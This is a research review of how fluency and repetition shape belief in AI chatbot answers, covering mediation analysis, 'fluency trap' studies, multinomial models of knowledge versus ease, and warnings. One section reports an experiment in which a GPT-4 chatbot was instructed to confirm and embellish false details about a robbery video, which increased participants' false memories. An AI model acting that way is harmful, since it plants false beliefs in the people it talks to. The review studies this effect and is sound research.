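A mediation test separates the effect of polish on ratings into the part that works through felt ease and the part that works through other routes. Polish is 1 for the easy version and 0 for the hard one. Polish raises felt ease by a, and the rating rises by b with each point of ease among people who read the same version. The effect through ease is therefore a × b, and the effect through other routes is c. If polish adds 1.5 points of ease, the rating rises by 0.2 with each point of ease, and the total gain is 1.0, then ease accounts for 0.3 points of the gain and other routes account for 0.7.

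The weak point is b, because researchers can randomly assign the two versions but not how easy the text feels. A reader who already believes an answer may find it easier for that reason, as Nahon and colleagues' work suggests, and b would then look larger than it should. One remedy is to add a second manipulation unrelated to content, such as telling some readers that a special typeface makes the text easy to read. People discount ease when they can see where it comes from, so any effect of ease should shrink in this group, while the effect of good reasons should remain.

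Ease is also hard to measure, because bored readers can read as quickly as comfortable ones, and readers who like an answer may call it easy for that reason alone. An experiment should therefore record both reading time and readers' own ratings of ease. It should also include true and false answers, and show some readers one version of an answer and others both.

Very little research comes close to answering this question. An undated Utrecht University page about a PhD project says that no research has investigated how much of wording's effect on how convincing a text is comes from processing fluency. That is a little too strong, because Mao and colleagues cite research on financial disclosures in which more readable text raised readers' confidence by feeling easier to read. For AI answers, though, the claim seems about right. In terms of the equations, the results from Huschens and colleagues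 imply that *a* is above zero but the total effect on trust is close to zero, which leaves little effect for ease to explain.

### The "fluency trap"

Two papers report a "fluency trap" in AI text, but they mean different things by it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mainly for readers' tendency to take polish as a sign of truth and so believe fluent fabrications. The researchers showed 81 people short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" or a molecule called "Theanine-B". The false summaries matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Participants rated each from 0 ("completely fabricated") to 10 ("completely factual").

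When the text had no label, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues say this confirms the trap.

A non-significant difference in a sample this small is weak evidence that readers cannot tell true from false. Each participant rated only one unlabelled summary. If the three groups were the same size, 54 people rated a false summary and 27 rated a true one. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about two thirds of a standard deviation in favour of the false texts to a quarter in favour of the true ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), across thousands of ratings of chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine, people rated correct answers as slightly more accurate than wrong ones (d = 0.16). That effect is well within the interval. Researchers would need about 600 people in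 each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Another problem is that the unlabelled false summaries were about silk and matcha, while the only unlabelled true one was about quantum computing. People may rate a text about quantum computing lower because the subject seems strange, whether or not the text is accurate.

Even a gap of exactly zero between the gains for true and false summaries would not show that fluency caused the ratings. Zhang and colleagues made the true and false summaries equally fluent, so there was no clumsy version to compare them with. They also excluded anyone with expert knowledge of the subjects. Someone who knows little about Chinese dynasties cannot spot an invented one, however well or badly the sentence reads. Ignorance alone would therefore produce the result, and any other explanation that predicts the same gain for true and false answers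 would also fit it.

The participants' comments are better evidence. One wrote that the texts "sound believable and well written", and another judged accuracy by how the text "was worded and flowed", so some readers evidently use style as a guide. But these comments do not show how much style affected their ratings, or whether they were responding to ease of reading or to the impression of an expert author. To test the effect of style, researchers could write polished and clumsy versions of both a true and a false summary for every topic.

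*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes a "fluency trap" in which GPT-4's text passes as human. In the study, 154 people made 918 judgments of news fragments, rating on separate scales how legitimate the content seemed and whether a human or a machine had written it. On the authorship scale, where lower means more human, GPT-4 averaged 0.20, and the other six models in the paper's table averaged between 0.44 and 0.58.

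Readers can doubt a story they think a journalist wrote, or believe a paragraph they know a chatbot wrote, so mistaking a machine's text for a person's is not the same as believing something false. Loth and colleagues include fluency in their causal diagram as the route from the model to the reader's judgment, but they did not measure any feature of the text, such as sentence length or grammatical errors. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, averaged 0.468, which would be unexpected if more fluent text simply seemed more human. The 918 judgments were spread over a pool of 2,301 fragments, so differences between the fragments people happened to see could also affect the averages. Loth and colleagues describe their results as causal hypotheses that need randomized experiments.

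### When ease is worth trusting

The theory behind the fluency trap is better than the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues draw on costly signalling, the idea that a signal is reliable only if it is hard to fake. Articulate prose used to require education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign of competence. A language model can easily produce the same prose whether a claim is true or false, so articulate prose is no longer a useful sign of competence.

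Cue validity makes this precise. Suppose that half of the statements a person meets are true, and that 70% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones feel easy. The probability that an easy statement is true is:

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 58%

Ease raises the probability from 50% to 58%. Difficulty lowers it to 37.5%, because 30% of true statements and 50% of false ones feel hard. Now suppose that polish makes 90% of both kinds feel easy:

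(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 50%

How easy a statement is to read no longer indicates whether it is true. This causes harm when readers still treat easy statements as 58% likely to be true and hard ones as 37.5% likely.

| Text and reader | Average belief in true statements | Average belief in false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, reader uses ease correctly | 52% | 48% |
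| Polished text, reader keeps the old habit | 56% | 56% |
| Polished text, reader ignores ease | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the reader who keeps the old habit of judging truth by ease becomes too trusting by about six percentage points on average and loses a slight ability to tell true from false. Both effects are small because ease was never a strong guide to truth. Polish could do great damage this way only if ease separated true from false much better in everyday life.

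The probability that an answer is correct, judged before considering its style, usually matters more than the style itself. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a reader who ignores its style should still be 90% confident in a typical answer. High ratings of polished answers can therefore be reasonable even if ease of reading has no effect on them.

Some kinds of ease are harder to fake than others. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, point out that a coherent, logically valid argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one. Ease that comes from coherence can be a fair reason for belief, unlike ease that comes from repetition or colour contrast. Language models have made smooth wording nearly universal, but an incoherent argument should still feel difficult to a reader who follows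 the reasoning.

People can also learn that ease of processing is no longer a useful sign of truth. Unkelbach's participants learned through training that it signalled falsehood, but chatbot users who never discover which answers were wrong get no such training.

### Repetition in AI use

A user may see the same claim repeated within one answer, across a conversation, or after asking again or trying another model. The illusory truth effect could in principle apply in all of these cases. Very few experiments have tested this directly, and none seems to have shown people the same AI claim once or several times and then compared their belief in it with their belief in new claims.

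Within a single answer, the first statement of a claim probably produces most of the increase in belief, as it does with trivia, and restating the claim may make readers suspicious, as in the microcredit interview. A good experiment would state a claim either once or three times in answers of equal length, then test belief a day later, when readers may have forgotten the repetition.

Asking the same question again is different, because agreement between answers can be real evidence. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) showed users ten responses to one prompt. (Stochasticity is the randomness that makes a model answer differently each time.) One participant said the overlap made the model seem reliable, and another said disagreement would reduce their trust. Kim and colleagues' interviewees reasoned similarly, and one trusted ChatGPT less because it answered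 simple questions inconsistently.

These users were making an inference rather than mistaking a feeling for truth, and the inference has a little validity. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 answers from a language model by generating five samples for each question and measuring how often they contradicted one another. A wrong answer showed more contradiction than a right one about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The check cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. Different chatbots may also share such errors if they learned them from the same web pages, so three models that agree are not three independent sources.

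### False memories after a misleading chat

The closest research on repetition during a conversation concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The first group filled in a written survey, the second answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third answered a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on their answers. A control group did not answer these questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and most took it again a week later.

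| Group | False details remembered immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. The GPT-4 chatbot did more harm than the survey or the scripted chatbot. The scripted chatbot did not reliably do more harm than the survey, so a chat window alone seems to make little difference.

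The chatbot repeated false details, but it also confirmed wrong answers, as the researchers had instructed. A participant who said yes to the question about the camera was told that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that a robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing one. Participants also believed they were talking to a police chatbot. Repetition, agreement, invented detail and apparent authority would all make participants more likely to accept false details, and the design cannot separate their effects.

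The control group may better show the effect of repetition. Its members first saw the false details in the memory test, and when they retook it a week later, their false memories had nearly doubled. The details may have felt familiar the second time, but fading memories of the video could produce the same rise.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared reading with conversation. After 180 people read an article, some read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. People who talked to the misleading chatbot formed the most false memories. People who read the misleading summary formed slightly more than the control group, but the difference was not reliable with 36 people per group (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting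 slight misinformation*).

The same model wrote the summaries and ran the chats, so fluent prose alone is unlikely to account for the difference. Of all the groups that used AI, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, whereas repetition of trivia usually makes people more confident. Conversation may instead confuse people about what they read. The test asked whether a point had appeared in the article, and a person can get that wrong without believing the point.

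### Why simulated participants cannot fill the gap

Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for people. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* gives good reasons not to test repetition this way, although it would be inexpensive. In the study, four models each played a social media user scrolling through five short feeds, each containing the same statement. The models then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

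Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points in Gemma-3-4b-it and 1.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it had no reliable effect in GPT-5-nano. In Qwen, it raised ratings of importance even more than ratings of truth, which looks like a mere-exposure effect. A researcher could therefore get a large effect or none depending on the model they chose. Choosing the model that best matches human results requires already having those results, which mostly don't exist for AI answers.

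The other tweets in the feed and the statements themselves each accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings. Ratings hardly changed when the researchers reran the same simulation, even at a setting meant to make a model's output more varied. The 336,000 ratings therefore don't measure how much people differ from one another, which is a large part of what human experiments measure.

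The five feeds were also still in the model's context window when it gave its ratings, so forgetting played no part, whereas in people the effect fades over days and weeks. There is also no reason to assume that a model has a feeling of ease that it could mistake for truth. Its truth ratings may rise after repetition because it is reproducing a pattern from human writing, so the rise cannot show which mechanism operates in human readers.

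## Whether knowing the subject protects a reader

Most experiments on illusory truth, including the one by Kim and colleagues on AI answers, test people who know little about the subject. Chatbot users often know something about it, and psychologists long assumed that such knowledge overrides any feeling of ease. Dechêne and colleagues concluded from their 2010 review that repetition affects belief only when people are unsure whether a statement is true, because otherwise they judge it by what they know.

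### Statements that contradict what people know

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption in two experiments. They chose statements using general-knowledge norms, which record how many people can answer a question. Some statements concerned facts most people know, so a false version, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", contradicted common knowledge. Others concerned obscure facts.

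Norms do not show what any one participant knows, so in the first experiment the researchers also gave people a knowledge test at the end. Repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted a fact that the participant got right on the test. Fazio and colleagues call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

The standard for "known" was loose, though. According to Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, a false statement counted as known if 60% of the people in the norming sample had responded to it correctly, so many participants may not have known it was false. The test at the end may also have overstated what people knew, because it showed the true and false versions together and asked which was right. Someone who picks the Pacific when both oceans are on the screen may not think of the Pacific when reading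 a sentence that mentions only the Atlantic.

### Two models of how knowledge and ease combine

The second experiment asked how often people rely on ease when they also have knowledge. Fazio and colleagues compared two multinomial models, which explain people's "true" and "false" answers as the result of a few hidden steps, each with its own probability. Both models have the same three quantities:

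- K is the probability that the reader retrieves the relevant knowledge and so answers correctly.
- F is the probability that the reader relies on ease and so answers "true".
- G is the probability that a reader who has neither to go on guesses "true".

The models differ in which step comes first. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on ease only if the search fails:

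P("true" | false statement) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

P("true" | true statement) = K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

In the fluency-first model, people consult their knowledge only if they have not already relied on ease:

P("true" | false statement) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

P("true" | true statement) = F + (1 − F)K + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose a reader knows 60% of the facts in question (K = 0.6) and guesses "true" half the time (G = 0.5). Suppose ease plays no part in judging new statements (F = 0) but decides the answer for 20% of repeated ones (F = 0.2).

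| | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| False statements accepted | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The difference in the last row measures discrimination, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. If knowledge comes first, discrimination stays at K however often the reader sees the statements. Repetition then creates only a response bias, making the reader more likely to answer "true" whether the statement is true or false. If fluency comes first, discrimination falls to (1 − F)K, because the reader sometimes answers before consulting what they know.

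Both models predict the same acceptance rate for true statements, because K + (1 − K)F equals F + (1 − F)K. Their predictions differ only for false statements, by K × F, or 12 percentage points in the example. When people know almost nothing about the statements, K is close to zero and so is the difference. Decades of experiments with obscure trivia therefore could not show which model was right.

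The disagreement matters most for readers who know a lot. In the next table, G stays at 0.5 and F at 0.2 for repeated statements, and only the reader's knowledge varies.

| Share of the facts the reader knows | False statements accepted when new | When repeated, knowledge first | When repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 60% | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% | 24% |

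If readers check a statement against what they know before relying on how easily they process it, repetition hardly affects an expert. If they rely on fluency first, repetition adds more false beliefs for the expert than for the novice, since the novice would have accepted many of the false statements anyway.

In the second experiment, the fluency-first model fitted people's answers well and the knowledge-first model did not. This result became the main evidence that knowing the subject gives a reader little protection.

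### What the result depended on

Two research groups have since shown that the comparison was less decisive than it looked. One problem is that the data could not determine the values in the knowledge-first model. Suppose that people who lack the relevant knowledge accept 50% of new statements and 60% of repeated ones. These figures fit a guessing rate of 0.5, with F at 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones, but they fit a guessing rate of 0.375 equally well, with F at 0.2 and 0.36. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, solve this by setting F to zero for new statements, so that it measures only what repetition adds.

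The other, more serious problem is that Fazio and colleagues assumed people know true and false statements equally well. Schmidt and Heck point out that this depends on the wording of the false version. Almost anyone can see that the Mediterranean is not the largest ocean on Earth, but more people would wrongly accept the Atlantic. If the falsehoods are harder to recognise than the truths, the assumption puts the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage, while the fluency-first model can partly compensate for the error by adjusting F.

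Shechter and Klauer give two reasons to expect such a difference. First, a true statement closely matches the memory that supports it, so it brings that memory to mind more readily than a false statement would. Second, a reader who recalls the relevant fact still has to notice that a false statement contradicts it. Someone who reads that desert animals are often nocturnal, "which means they sleep during the night", has to recall that nocturnal animals sleep by day and then notice the contradiction.

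When Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the 2015 data and allowed knowledge of true and false statements to differ, the knowledge-first model fitted well. It estimated that people retrieved the relevant knowledge for 68% of the well-known true statements but only 26% of the false statements they were expected to recognise as false. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be anywhere between 5% and 48%. If the model is right, participants often accepted falsehoods they should have recognised because the relevant knowledge didn't come to mind as they read.

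Shechter and Klauer refitted the models to seven data sets from six papers, including those of Fazio and colleagues. The original fluency-first model usually did better than the original knowledge-first model. Once they allowed people's knowledge to be weaker for false statements than for true ones, neither model did better overall. The data thought to show that people rely on fluency before knowledge are therefore compatible with either order.

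### New experiments with conflicting results

Schmidt and Heck ran three online experiments in German, with 170, 208 and 240 participants. They used 96 trivia statements, half well known and half obscure. People in an earlier study had judged the well-known statements correctly 89% of the time and had done hardly better than chance on the obscure ones. Participants first rated how interesting 36 statements were, then judged those 36 and 36 new ones as true or false.

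The researchers introduced a new step, telling participants beforehand what share of the statements was true. One group expected 70% to be true and the other 30%. This information should change how people guess, but it can't change what they know, and on the usual account it has no obvious bearing on how easy a repeated statement feels. The researchers could therefore use it to check whether K, F and G measure knowledge, fluency and guessing. The second and third experiments also paid participants for correct answers and gave them regular feedback on their accuracy. In the third, the stated shares were 75% and 25%.

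In the first experiment, both the knowledge-first and fluency-first models fitted the data. In the second and third, the fluency-first model fitted comfortably and the original knowledge-first model did not fit. A version of the knowledge-first model with separate knowledge of true and false statements only narrowly passed both times, at the 1% threshold the researchers had registered in advance. Standard measures that reward good fit and penalise extra complexity favoured the fluency-first model in all three experiments.

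An analysis that allowed individuals to differ gave less uniform results. It favored the modified knowledge-first model in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model in the third. Schmidt and Heck conclude that repetition probably reduces discrimination, but that they cannot yet reject the alternative.

The raw results of the third experiment show why the choice is hard. The table gives the percentage of true statements accepted minus the percentage of false statements accepted.

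| Participants expected | Kind of statement | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% true | Well known | 51.6 | 43.5 |
| 75% true | Obscure | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| 25% true | Well known | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| 25% true | Obscure | 10.5 | 9.6 |

Repetition made people worse at telling true statements from false ones when they knew the subject, but had little effect on their already poor performance when they did not. This is roughly what the fluency-first model predicts. But with the researchers' estimates for the group that expected mostly true statements, that model implies a fall of about 15 points for well-known statements, while the modified knowledge-first model implies a fall of about 3. The observed fall was 8 points. Some people may rely on fluency first and others on knowledge first, and Schmidt and Heck suggest a model that would sort participants into these two groups.

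Their doubts about F are at least as important as the comparison. In the second and third experiments, F for repeated statements was three to four times larger among people who expected most statements to be true than among the other group (0.26 against 0.08 in the third). It is hard to see why that expectation would make a sentence so much easier to process. F could include recognition, familiarity or the coherence of ideas in memory, as well as ease of processing. People may also treat having seen a statement before as better evidence that it is true when they believe most of the statements in front of them are true, which would be sensible.

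Shechter and Klauer reached the opposite conclusion from two experiments with 324 participants in total. They reasoned that the models' predictions differ most for statements people are sure are false, so they added blatantly false statements to the usual mix. The first experiment used 120 sets of three closely matched statements: one true, one plausible but false, and one implausible. Each of its 198 participants saw one statement from each set.

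Repetition had an average effect of d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The fluency-first model cannot readily explain this pattern, because it predicts the largest rise for falsehoods that people recognise. It clearly failed to fit, even after the researchers allowed implausible statements to feel harder to process and to gain less ease from repetition. The knowledge-first model fitted well, but it needed five adjustable parameters to explain six acceptance rates, so the test was not very demanding. The most flexible fluency-first version had just as many adjustable parameters and still failed, so the comparison is fairer than it first appears.

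The second experiment, with 126 students in a laboratory, kept the statements the same and changed how easily people could recall what they knew. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is "an airplane without an engine", some participants read that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not, and others read an irrelevant fact. The helpful hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones.

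However, they did not reduce the repetition effect, and both models fitted poorly. The researchers favour the knowledge-first model because it fitted much better than the fluency-first model, but a statistical test also rejected it (p = 0.001). Repetition had a clear effect on true statements (d = 0.50) and no reliable effect on false ones (d = 0.14), the reverse of what both models predict. Neither model includes the possibility that reading a true statement once helps people recall the knowledge that supports it, which would produce this pattern.

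The two papers disagree less directly than they seem to, because they used different materials and tests. Schmidt and Heck used ordinary trivia and found that repetition raised acceptance of well-known falsehoods by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the experiment and on what participants expected. Shechter and Klauer found smaller effects when the falsehood was obvious. Both results rule out the claim that knowledge makes repetition harmless. The stronger reading of the 2015 paper, that knowledge gives no protection at all, is also wrong, because in all of these experiments people accepted far fewer of the falsehoods they knew about than the obscure ones.

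Telling people to try harder may not be enough to make them use their knowledge. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a paper in Vanderbilt University's repository, describes an experiment in which a prompt meant to motivate participants did not change how much repetition influenced them, even when they had relevant knowledge.

### Obviously false claims

Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2018 that repetition did not increase belief in claims that hardly anyone believes, such as "The Earth is a perfect square". This may not be a limit on the illusory truth effect, because a true-or-false question may be too blunt to detect a small change in belief. Someone who goes from thinking a claim is certainly false to thinking it almost certainly false will still answer "false".

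Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, asked for ratings from −50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true") and showed each repeated statement five times instead of once. The 16 statements included "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", and in an earlier study no more than one person in five had called any given one true. The 232 participants rated repeated statements −41.2 on average and new ones −43.6.

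Repetition reliably made absurd claims seem slightly less false (d = 0.28), but the difference was only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the average ratings for both repeated and new statements were very close to "definitely false". Lacassagne and colleagues also found that only 53% of participants rated repeated statements higher, while 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them lower.

They take this to mean that some people are more prone to the effect than others. However, the evidence that the effect truly reverses in some people is weak. The researchers selected the 28% because their scores were below zero, then tested whether those scores differed reliably from zero, so a reliable difference was almost guaranteed. With only eight repeated and eight new statements per person, many people would score below zero by chance.

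The tiny effect for absurd claims could mean that knowledge blocks most of the influence of repetition. It could also mean that repetition has the same influence on every claim, but that the influence shows less at the extremes. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed the second idea, and Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned it into an equation that they could fit directly to people's answers:

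P("true") = Φ((p + f − 0.5) ÷ 0.5)

p is the plausibility of the statement, and f is the boost from repetition, which is zero for new statements. Φ converts any number into a probability using the bell curve. People answer "true" when their impression of a statement, which varies around p + f, exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

When Aktepe and Heck fitted the equation to data from an experiment with 80 statements of widely varying plausibility, they estimated a boost of 0.068. This moves the impression up by 0.136 standard deviations. The same shift produces very different changes in the answers, if one leaves aside differences between people and between statements:

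| New statement accepted by | Accepted after repetition by | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.4% | 5.4 points |
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 points |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 points |

Aktepe and Heck compared this constant boost with three alternatives: a boost that is larger for plausible claims, for implausible claims, or for claims in the middle. Assuming the four models were equally likely beforehand, the constant boost had a 98% probability given this data set and over 99% given a second one. The earlier analysis by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook could not have shown this, because it tested only where the effect peaked and had little power to tell a constant boost from one that is larger in the middle.

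The boost is constant only on the scale of impressions that the model assumes. Aktepe and Heck note that another equally common way of converting impressions to probabilities would make the boost look larger for extreme statements. The data therefore cannot show whether repetition affects some hidden degree of belief equally for all claims. The data do show that what people say changes most when they are unsure.

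A constant boost also makes the modest protection in the experiments by Shechter and Klauer less surprising. Almost everyone rejects blatant falsehoods both before and after repetition, so the effect would look smaller for them even if knowledge did nothing to block it. The constant-boost model treats knowledge as part of a statement's plausibility and does not specify whether people retrieve it before or after they notice that the statement is easy to process. It may be the more useful of the two approaches for predicting how many people will accept a given claim.

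The same reasoning applies to conspiracy theories. Béna and colleagues found that repetition had a smaller effect on belief in conspiracy claims than in trivia. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* points out that participants found the conspiracy claims less plausible to begin with, so the psychological effect of repetition could be the same for both. A fair comparison needs conspiracy claims and trivia that people find equally plausible before repetition.

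### Age

People gain knowledge as they age, so comparing age groups is another way to examine whether knowledge protects readers. The basic illusory truth effect appears at every age. Ye and colleagues cite studies with participants from 5 to 80 years old, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes susceptibility from early childhood onwards.

Older adults may nevertheless use their knowledge more. Schmidt and Heck cite a 2017 study by Brashier and colleagues in which older adults did so, and better resisted the effect of repetition when they knew a statement was false. This fits the knowledge-first model and not the fluency-first one. By contrast, of the data sets that Shechter and Klauer refitted, the one that most clearly favoured the fluency-first model came from a study by Fazio and Sherry that included children.

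Two studies with different materials are not enough to establish that people shift from relying on ease to relying on knowledge as they grow older. But the comparison suggests why college students, who make up many of the samples, may be a poor guide to experienced professionals. It also gives a reason to doubt that either model describes everyone.

### Experts reading AI answers

In the models, K concerns a reader's knowledge of the particular claim, not of the subject as a whole. People tend to ask chatbots about what they don't know, so an expert's K for the questions she asks may be much lower than her general expertise implies. A cardiologist who could spot nearly any error in an answer about heart disease may mostly ask a chatbot about other things, such as a patient's rare skin condition.

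Partial knowledge could even make a wrong answer more convincing, if a reader recognises some of its details as true. In the answer about the Moon and the Mariana Trench, a space expert would recognise the twelve astronauts, but would need to know about deep-sea dives or pay attention to the logic to spot the error. Expertise should therefore help more when the error lies in a part of the answer the expert knows about.

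An early study of programmers fits this account. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, with the answers people gave there. They judged that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. In a small user study, programmers still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They mentioned how comprehensive and well written the answers were.

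The error rate comes from a 2023 chatbot and is weak evidence about current models. The study is still relevant because people with training in the field missed a large share of the mistakes in answers meant for people like them. However, it had few participants and no comparison group of non-programmers, so it does not show how much expertise helped. Non-programmers would presumably have missed far more.

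The study also does not show why the programmers missed the errors. They may have lacked the knowledge needed to spot them, or they may have shown knowledge neglect, meaning they had the knowledge but did not use it, because the answer read well or seemed thorough.

Experts may check less carefully when they expect a source to be right. Schmidt and Heck found that repetition had more influence on people who had learned that most statements were true. A professional who has found a chatbot reliable for months may have learned to expect the same of its answers. If this expectation has the same effect outside trivia, chatbots' remaining errors would become harder to catch as the chatbots improve, even for readers who could recognise them. No one seems to have tested this with AI answers yet.

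A small change to the usual study design could show whether readers accept errors because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they fail to use it. Researchers could first ask doctors or programmers open questions to establish what each person can recall unprompted. A week or two later, the same people would judge AI answers that contradict some of those facts, with some seeing a polished version and others a plain one. If readers rely first on what they know, they should reject nearly all the errors they could have corrected themselves, whatever the style. If they rely first on how easy the text is to read, they should accept noticeably more of those errors in the polished version.

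## Whether warnings, labels and corrections reduce the effect

Readers often accept claims they know enough to reject, so a message that makes them doubt a text might help them use their knowledge. The table lists the kinds of message researchers have tried and the nearest chatbot equivalents.

| Message | In a trivia experiment | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Some of these statements are false | A line under the chat window that the system can make mistakes |
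| Warning about the bias | Repetition makes statements seem truer | Advice that a well-written answer can still be wrong |
| Cue on one claim | A "false" label, or a source known to be unreliable | "I'm not sure, but" before an answer, or colour on a doubtful phrase |
| Later correction | Feedback on which statements were false | The user finds out that the answer was wrong |

A chatbot's disclaimer is a general warning because it is the same for every answer and doesn't identify which claims to doubt. A notice that an AI wrote the text is a different kind of label because it identifies the author without addressing whether any claim is true.

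### General warnings

Ye and colleagues compared experiments where researchers told people that some statements were false with experiments where they did not. The table gives the size of the illusory truth effect in each group and the number of effect sizes used to estimate it.

| When the warning came | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure phase | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43), 163 effect sizes | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.57), 41 effect sizes |
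| Test phase | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48), 66 effect sizes | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.49), 41 effect sizes |

Neither difference was reliable after the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. A warning just before the test seems to have no effect. The effect of a warning at the exposure phase is less clear. If the two groups are independent, the gap of 0.10 has an interval from about −0.05 to 0.25, so this warning could have no effect or remove half of the bias.

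Jalbert and colleagues reported in 2020 that a warning reduced the illusory truth effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, call the reduction substantial and write that the warning told participants that a relatively large proportion of the statements in the exposure phase was false. According to Ye and colleagues, the warning helped only when it came with the instructions for reading the statements. This fits Gilbert's proposal that people at first believe what they read. If so, a warning given before the test would come too late.

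This experiment and the pooled result could disagree for several reasons. Jalbert and colleagues varied the warning within their own research, while the meta-analysis compares whole studies that also differ in their statements and tasks. Articles did not report whether participants received a warning at exposure for 162 of the 366 effect sizes, or at test for 259, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate this from each study's other features. They also counted a mild remark that some statements were false as a warning, alongside stronger ones, and included experiments that put cues on individual statements. They left out interventions designed to reduce the effect, which may have removed some of the strongest warnings.

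Ye and colleagues also suggest that asking people to rate the truth of statements already works as a warning, so an explicit one may add little.

The pooled result therefore does not refute the finding by Jalbert and colleagues. It suggests that a routine remark that some statements are false changes little, while a warning that a large share are false may do more if it comes early enough. Most of the effect sizes for which warning status is known come from people who had received some kind of warning, so the usual illusory truth effect is largely what remains after people have learned that they may be reading falsehoods.

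Bell and colleagues tested a more realistic reason for doubt, the amount of advertising in what people read. In their first experiment, 527 people online read 60 statements about products with invented brand names. Each statement was labelled as advertising, labelled as the result of a scientific study, or left unlabelled. For one group, 60% of the statements were advertising and 20% came from studies. For the other group, these proportions were reversed. After ten arithmetic problems, participants rated the truth of these 60 statements and 60 new ones.

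Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones, and the proportion of advertising made no difference, although the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small one. People seem to notice the proportion. In earlier work by the same group, those who had seen more advertising more often guessed that a statement came from an advert. But they did not use that knowledge when they judged truth. The effect of repetition disappeared only in a second experiment, in which people judged each statement's truth as they first read it.

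Advertising claims can be true, so a page of adverts gives less reason for doubt than a message that most statements are false. People do respond to extreme warnings. Bell and colleagues note that when Unkelbach and Stahl told participants that every statement in the exposure phase was false, the participants interpreted ease of processing accordingly. A chatbot's disclaimer is much milder, since it warns that errors are possible without giving a rate.

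### Warnings about the bias itself

There is less evidence on telling people that repetition makes statements seem truer. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues gives no estimate for such warnings because it does not cover interventions to reduce the effect. Bell and colleagues conclude that warnings do not fully eliminate the effect, citing Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017).

Warnings are unlikely to remove the effect completely, because readers still have the difficult task of noticing that a statement feels familiar, judging how much of its plausibility comes from that familiarity, and correcting by the right amount. They may overcorrect, as careful readers seemed to do with odd text colours. If repetition works by linking ideas in memory, there may also be no separate feeling to correct for.

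The equivalent advice for AI answers is even harder to follow. People in a trivia experiment can try to remember whether they have seen a statement before. Readers of a polished answer have no unpolished version to compare it with, and the explanations that make it convincing may also be good reasons to believe it.

### Cues attached to a particular claim

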